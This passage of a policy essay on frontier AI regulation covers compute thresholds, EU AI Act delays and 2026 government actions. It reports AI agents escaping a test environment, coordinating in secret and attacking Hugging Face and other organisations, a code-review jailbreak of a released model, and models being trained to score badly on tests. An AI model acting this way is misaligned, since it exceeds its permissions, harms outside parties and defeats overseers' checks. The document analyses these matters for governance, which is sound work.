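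The statements said little about how strict each practice should be. Two experts can both want a third-party audit even if one would block a model after a single unauthorised action and the other would allow one such action per 1,000 tasks. They disagree about the test's strictness, which is $s$ in the loss formula.

Some scientists now want more specific requirements. In an open letter from October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and register serious incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). They want developers to keep the most advanced models isolated from outside networks at first, under independent supervision. A letter attracts people who already agree with it, so the number of signatures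 doesn't show how many scientists would have refused to sign.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the appeal. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering errors and does not see them as signs of an existential risk. But if engineers left gaps in a test environment, a containment standard could still have prevented the incident. People who disagree about whether AI threatens humanity could therefore support the same rule about isolating models during tests. They would be much less likely to agree on how long the isolation should last or how much delay it justifies.

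Specialists also disagree about which risks a regulator's limited staff should work on. Dagens PS reports that Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against devoting all its supervisory resources to cybersecurity and loss of control. If a unit of 36 people investigates one more runaway agent, it has less time to investigate manipulation or threats to fundamental rights.

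### How much risk, and how soon

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people about the size of the danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, about 15% of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10% when the question asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is one way the first outcome could happen, so its probability should not be higher. Different respondents may have answered each version, but the inconsistency is still a reason not to write either number into law.

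The answers about timing depended even more on the wording. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but on machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. A government that based its timetable for new standards on such a forecast would have to be ready to revise the timetable often.

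The same survey found broad support for giving safety research higher priority, but respondents split fairly evenly over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better. Researchers therefore disagree about how much progress they would give up for safety.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a wider disagreement in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave it 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

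Differences of this size can reverse a decision even if everyone agrees on what share of the risk a safeguard would remove. Suppose the $1 billion safeguard from the earlier example would remove 3% of whatever risk there is of the $1 trillion catastrophe. An expert who puts that risk at 5% would value the safeguard at $1.5 billion and consider a rule requiring it well calibrated. An expert who puts the risk at 0.38% would value it at about $114 million, roughly a ninth of its cost, and consider the same rule a false restriction.

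FRI's forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

In FRI's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put the arrival of AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. These dates are late partly because FRI's definition is demanding and requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But FRI also thinks recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so a regulator that relies on the median should probably prepare for earlier dates too. However, experts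 who underestimate what models can do do not necessarily underestimate how much harm the models will cause, because a more capable model can also be better controlled.

### What a panel of experts can settle

Agreement among experts is strong evidence when they have examined different facts and could have caught each other's mistakes, but weaker when they have all read the same few test results. The rating agencies' agreement about mortgage securities before 2008 was weak in this way. If 50 specialists all base their opinion of a model on a test that the model recognised as a test, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the test result.

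A regulator could ask its experts, as it might ask developers, to predict how often models will exceed their permissions, and then give more weight to the experts who predict well. But an expert who is good at predicting refund errors may be no better than others at estimating the chance of losing control of a model.

Who sits on a panel also affects how strict its recommendations are. A panel of company engineers would know most about the cost of a safeguard, but some would own shares in a company that had to pay for it. A panel of the October letter's signatories would probably recommend stricter containment than one chosen by LeCun. Neither the 2023 survey of practices nor AI Impacts' survey included a question about what failure rate people would accept in return for a useful agent. Even if they had, the answers would have come mostly from people who build or study AI, while much of the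 harm from a serious failure would fall on others.

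## How quickly AI rules in force go out of date

A legislature has to write definite rules, which then stay the same while AI changes. The best-documented case is the compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above $10^{26}$ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California used the same figure in its September 2025 law on frontier models.

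### Why legislators counted computation

Legislators wanted to identify dangerous models before anyone could use them, but little can be measured about a model that does not exist yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for measuring the computation used in training. It correlates with what a model can do, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check the estimate without seeing the model. It is also expensive, so a high threshold applies only to rich companies.

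The estimate itself is simple. Training uses about six operations per token (a short piece of text) for each active parameter, one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. The total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives $4.06 \times 10^{25}$.

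A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, so a regulator that asks for both could catch a large lie. But a developer that used $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP could report half of that and stay within the limit, and the gap would look like ordinary estimation error. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators still depend on figures that developers report themselves.

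The threshold was a late addition to the AI Act, which originally regulated AI systems by their use. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the threshold for departing from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a technology works.

### How the line ages

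Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a capability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023 takes

$$C_t = \frac{10^{25}}{r^t}$$

after $t$ years. Meanwhile, training budgets grow, so more models cross the line. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. The table combines their forecast with two possible values of $r$.

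| End of year | FLOP needed, falling threefold a year | FLOP needed, falling sixfold a year | Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ | 4 (actual count) |
| 2024 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 23 (18–27) |
| 2025 | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 45 (32–64) |
| 2026 | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 77 (51–119) |
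| 2027 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{21}$ | 117 (76–201) |
| 2028 | $4.1 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 165 (103–306) |

Nobody knows the value of $r$ at the frontier, because the experiments that would measure it are prohibitively expensive. But either rate would soon make a capability that only rich companies could once afford affordable to many others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Anthropic's chief executive said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, $10^{25}$ FLOP cost about $8 million. Three years of improvement would reduce this to about $300,000 at the threefold rate and $40,000 at the sixfold rate, even if chips got no cheaper.

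Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computation, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would train released models, and divided this among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. Their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak check because they fitted it to data from those years. Its figure of 23 for 2024 is close to Epoch AI's count of 24. A later Epoch AI list, ending in mid-2025, has 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that might be.

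Other forecasts are much less certain. Erben and colleagues' forecasts range from 25 to 2,007 models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. The Act also won't cover every model above the threshold, since some are available only in China and others may not count as general-purpose. Even so, Kumar and Manning's median forecast would mean about two models per staff member by the end of 2026 if the AI Office's safety unit still had the 36 staff that Stan reported.

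The computation threshold therefore covers older models that no longer stand out and misses newer ones that reach the same capability with less computation. Raising it would reduce unnecessary restrictions but leave a greater number of capable models without scrutiny.

### Computation that the line misses

Epoch AI, writing with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, argues that the measure itself is getting worse. When the EU drafted the Act, 90–99% of training computation went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers now get large gains from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step.

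OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training computation, though it has not confirmed this. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. A developer with a $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP model could use 10% more computation for reasoning training and finish at $9.9 \times 10^{24}$, just under the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold.

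Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, creates a wider gap. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training computation. At that ratio, a $10^{26}$ FLOP model could pass most of its ability to one trained with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The ratio may not hold for frontier models, but Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the computation used to train the smaller model.

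A model can also use more computation each time it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold imposes duties based on this computation. It lists using more computation per answer as one of four known ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model.

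If developers were only getting better at pre-training, regulators could keep up by changing the training computation threshold. Epoch AI doubts that changing it will be enough, because nobody knows how much each of the newer methods adds to capability or how the methods interact. However, Epoch AI, like Erben and colleagues, still finds training computation useful for identifying the frontier. Reasoning training is also growing so quickly that it could soon make up most of a model's training computation, which would make it much harder for a developer to stay under the threshold.

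### The EU's power to change the number

The Act's drafters expected the threshold to go out of date. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a measure it writes itself, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. They have three months to object, which they can extend to six. In six months, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by another 42% at the threefold rate. The Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

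In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief member states in September. In October, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published six outside studies on how to classify general-purpose models. In one, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of $10^{26}$ and reviews twice a year.

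According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold by April 2026. The EU had just amended other parts of the Act, but the threshold was still $10^{25}$ in the official text of 27 July 2026, more than two and a half years after negotiators had agreed on the Act.

This delay is hard to blame on ignorance, since governments and experts had both told the Commission that the number was out of date. It is less clear whether to raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues explain that more efficient training is a reason to lower it, while regulators' limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with AI are reasons to raise it.

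At the threefold rate, a model trained with just under $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 2023, 270 times the original line. A higher line makes sense if the aim is to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, but not if it is to examine every model that reaches a fixed level of danger. Some firms would also gain from the change. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French developer Mistral, took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, which is above the current line but well below the proposed one.

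Raising the compute threshold tenfold would delay growth in the number of models it covers by only about two years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above $10^{26}$ by the end of 2028, about as many as they expect above $10^{25}$ by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 models above $10^{26}$ by the start of 2030.

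The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP. ESM3 would have exceeded the threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below its threshold.

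### Standards that came too late

The EU AI Act sets general requirements, rather than numerical ones, for high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. It requires good data, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. Such requirements go out of date slowly, but until the standards exist, companies cannot be sure how to meet them.

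Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, listed this delay among the main obstacles. Member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities and inspection bodies that would apply the rules. The Commission proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, but no later than fixed dates.

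The final law kept only the fixed dates. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives them as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that have their own EU safety rules. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the delay is meant to ensure the standards are in place before enforcement begins. The new dates give companies more certainty than the Commission's proposal would have, but they don't guarantee the standards will be finished in time. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to postpone the duties a second time or enforce requirements whose details are still unsettled.

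The Commission estimated that its whole package could save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. It did no formal impact assessment, saying there were no policy options worth comparing. So the EU postponed protections by 12 to 16 months without formally weighing the savings against the harm that might occur in the meantime.

Standards bodies would probably take even longer to write an alignment standard for a general-purpose agent than one for an AI system that screens job applicants, and the agent would change more in that time.

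### Lines that adjust themselves

A relative threshold would move with the technology. It might, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing much more easily around that number than around one that keeps growing.

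The largest training run on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was for xAI's Grok-3, at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so a relative threshold would have been a tenth of that, $4.6 \times 10^{25}$. Six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are above it. They include Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more capable model from 2025 that probably took less computation. A relative threshold keeps the number of models manageable, but it still misses efficient ones. Epoch AI has no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of the time, so a regulator would have had to get the numbers from the developers.

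Erben and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate a relative threshold by choosing what to disclose. If one company announced a training run ten times larger than any before, the threshold would rise tenfold and could release its rivals' models from scrutiny, even though those models would be no less dangerous. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because a competitor's announcement could change their legal duties.

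Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute thresholds do. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from varied existing benchmarks into a simple measure of general capability, and using it to identify the most advanced models. This would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But it works only after training, while a compute threshold would give the regulator some warning earlier. A developer trying to avoid the rules could also train its model to score badly, and the regulator would have to replace benchmarks as models mastered them.

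*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* suggests measuring how widely people use a model. A bias in a model with 100 million users can do a lot of harm even if the model is not very capable. But reach is a poor guide to the risk of losing control, because an agent can escape a developer's own test environment before it has any customers, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

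A rule can also apply to companies instead of models. Epoch AI suggests this as a way to avoid arguments over what counts as training computation, and such a rule could cover everything a company builds, including models it uses only internally. California combines the two approaches, applying its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Accountants can check revenue, which does not depend on how a company trains its models. But these duties would not cover a start-up that distilled a dangerous model from a larger one, or a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything.

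A threshold based on spending would cover that laboratory, but it would also go out of date. Epoch AI finds that investment in the largest training runs has about tripled each year. A company whose spending grew at that rate would go from $100 million to $1 billion in about two years.

### If the line only decides who must answer questions

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds don't need to measure danger accurately. Epoch AI suggests that the goal could be to identify which models deserve scrutiny, without predicting exactly how capable they are. The strength of this defence depends on what developers must do when a model crosses the threshold. If 77 models crossed it and only 15 deserved scrutiny, the rules would cover 62 models unnecessarily. Preparing a $100,000 file for the regulator on each of those 62 would cost about $6 million in total, while running $10 million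 of tests on each would cost $620 million.

The EU threshold falls between these two cases, because developers of models above it must evaluate them, reduce their risks and report to the Commission. Developers can argue that a model poses no systemic risk, which should remove some false restrictions, but the AI Office needs staff to judge each argument.

The defence is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider an imperfect threshold acceptable partly because the Commission can designate such models individually, but it has to notice them first. The Act helps by requiring developers of general-purpose models to record how much computation they used and provide the figure on request. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported computation. This would identify developers that had under-reported or had found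 a more efficient way to train, and a regulator would have good reason to question both.

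## What governments knew when they acted on frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two frontier models and delayed a third, without any published standard for how safe a model had to be. Later that summer, governments learned that AI agents had attacked outside organisations weeks or months earlier. Reports of such cases can show how a decision went wrong, for example because officials did not use the test results. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often governments decide badly, because journalists mostly cover decisions that cause trouble and would hardly have reported a sound one based on a CAISI evaluation. It is also impossible to observe what attackers would have done with a model that a government held back.

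### The restrictions on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

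The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters, officials had already helped test Fable and approved its release. The decision to restrict the model began with a phone call on 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and had told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

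The next day Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic complained the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

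The jailbreak was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's findings, thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk from this technique. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce Fable's one demonstration of an attack.

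Officials had good evidence that someone could bypass the safeguards, but they also needed to know how much a bypass would add to what attackers could already do. Suppose the suspension cost Anthropic's customers $500 million, and officials feared an attack that would cost $50 billion. The suspension would be justified only if it lowered the chance of the attack by more than one percentage point. If attackers could get the same help from another model, it probably lowered the chance by much less.

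This information was easy to get. Anthropic had found by the evening of 12 June that other public models could discover the flaws, and CAISI could have repeated the comparison. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its director briefed officials, or was briefed, on what the model could do, but that the tests had little influence. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Wiles, a political strategist, had not usually dealt with AI policy day to day. Officials without technical training thus had more influence than the government's testers, both when the government imposed the restrictions and when it lifted them.

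Trust in the company also seems to have mattered. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's response to the government's concerns. A regulator that cannot judge a model may judge its developer instead, which is reasonable if a careless response suggests careless engineering. But relations were already bad because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

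The government may have had better reasons to act than the jailbreak. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to an earlier Mythos model. According to the report, officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Such reasons would help explain why the order covered Mythos, whose users had less need for a jailbreak. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that almost everything on the public record is second-hand, and that much of it comes from people with an interest in the outcome.

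If spying was the main worry, export controls at least applied to the right people. But they were badly targeted as a response to the jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the same technique, and the order shut out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped fix the flaw.

### What the following weeks showed

Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity.

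Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. It passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Programmers therefore got a less useful product, with little visible gain in safety.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI confirmed this, it would be the best evidence that the restriction was too strict as a response to the jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also publicly asked the government to lift the restriction. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether it was too strict as a response to foreign spying.

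A short suspension is easier to defend than an 18-day one. Because officials can restore access to a model but cannot undo an attack, suspending the model for a day or two to run the comparison might have been well calibrated even though the danger turned out to be small. Herrera and Nolan also cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. A standard that demanded them would make $b(s)$, the chance of stopping a safe model in the loss formula, equal to 1.

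The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting one with four criteria. Based on the public evidence, Amazon's finding would score roughly as follows.

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes users far beyond what existing tools can do | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
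| Breadth | It works for many different kinds of attack | Probably low, since it produced a list of flaws and one demonstration |
| Ease of use in an attack | It works on the first or second try | High for the prompt, though an attacker would still have to build the attack |
| Discoverability | Anyone can easily find out how to do it | High, since it is an ordinary request |

A reader would be alarmed by the last two rows alone, but not by the first two alone. The scale would clarify what the two sides disagreed about, but companies that sell models are drafting it, and they would prefer one that rarely forces a recall.

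The case could also make it harder for governments to learn about flaws in models. Amazon's researchers found a weakness and reported it, as a regulator should want, and within days their report had helped take down a product of a company in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Researchers at other companies may now hesitate to tell officials about minor flaws, as pilots hesitated to report mistakes to the FAA.

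### The delay of GPT-5.6

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) gives the model's advanced capabilities as the reason. OpenAI delayed the full public launch, and the administration later approved it. CAISI had a marginal role in both decisions, according to Transformer, and it is not publicly known what test results, if any, persuaded the officials who made them.

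The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival that argued. It complied, though it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

His distinction is useful. Releasing a model to a few organisations first lets them find faults before criminals have access, and it produces some of the knowledge from real use that Depp thinks regulators lack. Neither benefit requires the government to choose the organisations. If officials choose them without published criteria, an excluded company cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked political connections in Washington.

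No public evidence shows whether the delay prevented any harm. The approval is also weak evidence about the model's alignment, because a review of its hacking skill could have missed its tendency to attack targets outside its assigned task, which OpenAI found in later tests.

### An assessment with secret criteria

The administration had also set up a more regular procedure. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued on 2 June, created a voluntary assessment of models before release. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

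1. A small group of national security agencies builds a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before any release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The NSA's director also has authority over the standards, so the same official sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it. The federation objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. Semafor reports that the White House discussed its framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. Critics say nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test cars.

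Secrecy does have advantages. A published list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them. Semafor's columnist adds that early access gives the government a head start in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private. But if the White House has discussed the benchmark itself with the two companies, secrecy does little to prevent gaming by the developers that matter most, and mainly keeps the benchmark from independent researchers and smaller competitors.

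The same columnist doubts that there is much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s. That comparison supports openness more than secrecy, since aviation became safe largely because investigators published what they learned from crashes.

As a compromise, the federation proposes that research centres under government contract, such as one run by MITRE, check the assessments. They have secure facilities, so the test questions could stay secret while someone outside the NSA looked for errors, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. A public agency would separately publish the criteria for trusted partners. This arrangement would protect the assessment well against developers' influence, but less well against political pressure, since the centres depend on government contracts.

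Thirty days is enough time to run an existing test but probably not to build a new one. UK AISI, for example, needed five months to build Zero Energy, its simulated company network. The order concerns cyber capabilities, so a model could complete the procedure without anyone checking whether it stays within its authority. Outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is too strict or too lax, because they don't know the threshold or the scores.

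### Attacks discovered late

Even a good assessment before release comes too late to prevent harm a model does during its developer's testing. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

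OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI had therefore not foreseen that its agents could leave the test environment or that they would organise themselves.

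No government had information it could have acted on beforehand, and a duty to disclose known dangers would not have helped, because the developer did not know of the danger either. A rule about how securely developers must isolate such tests might have helped, because regulators can write one without predicting what the agents will do once they escape. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that US lawmakers responded by proposing a "kill switch" for models that pose severe risks. Such a switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it, and this attack ended a week before OpenAI identified its agents.

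Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests dated back to April.

The Australian government took longer to learn of another case. On 18 June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't find out until 10 September, 84 days later. In that time, the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable, and the EU gained its enforcement powers and sent its first formal questions. Officials took those steps without knowing about the incident, which was directly relevant to how dangerous AI agents were.

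This kind of delay includes both the time a developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to report it. The dates in the Medicare case do not show how long each took. Penalties for late reporting can speed up reporting, but they may slow detection if developers can reduce what they have to report by looking less carefully. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim noticed before the developer did, so a government that relies only on developers' reports will sometimes learn of incidents late.

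### The EU's first use of its powers

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. According to Mondaq, a developer can face a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

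More requests followed. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were sent a request about the incidents in October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

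Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told reporters that companies had reported incidents but that she still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. A binding request can obtain facts that a company would rather withhold, but not facts it never recorded. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers therefore urge the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their tests and computing power.

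Some lawyers also dispute that the Act covers the summer's incidents. They argue that it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer comes under the Act when its precautions fail, but a standard for test environments would have to apply before then.

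AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen has also said companies' warnings about their own models may be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This principle would penalise candour, because if two developers had equally dangerous models, only the one that admitted it would have to withhold its product.

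By early December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not confirmed any formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people who expected the Commission to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January, possibly for failing to assess the risks of their internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had more evidence by then than Lutnick did when he acted within a day of Jassy's call. But if the companies' test environments were still unsafe in August, they stayed unsafe during the months of questions unless the companies fixed them on their own.

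## Rules that draw on what developers and auditors know

The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic came after the attacks, but governments can also use developers' knowledge earlier. They can require developers to plan against their own models' failures and report what they learn. They can also place supervisors inside companies or have private specialists check the companies' work. These methods are easier for a regulator than writing a technical standard, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

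### Safety plans that developers write

A management-based rule usually works like this:

1. The developer works out how its model could cause serious harm.
2. It decides which test results would call for more safeguards, and which safeguards it would then add.
3. It publishes the plan or files it with the regulator.
4. It follows the plan and revises it as models and risks change.
5. The regulator penalises a developer that has no plan or breaks it.

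The developer's engineers do the analysis, so they can use know-how that they could not explain to an official. They can also revise a plan much faster than a legislature can amend a law. The regulator still has to distinguish serious analysis from analysis done only to satisfy the rule.

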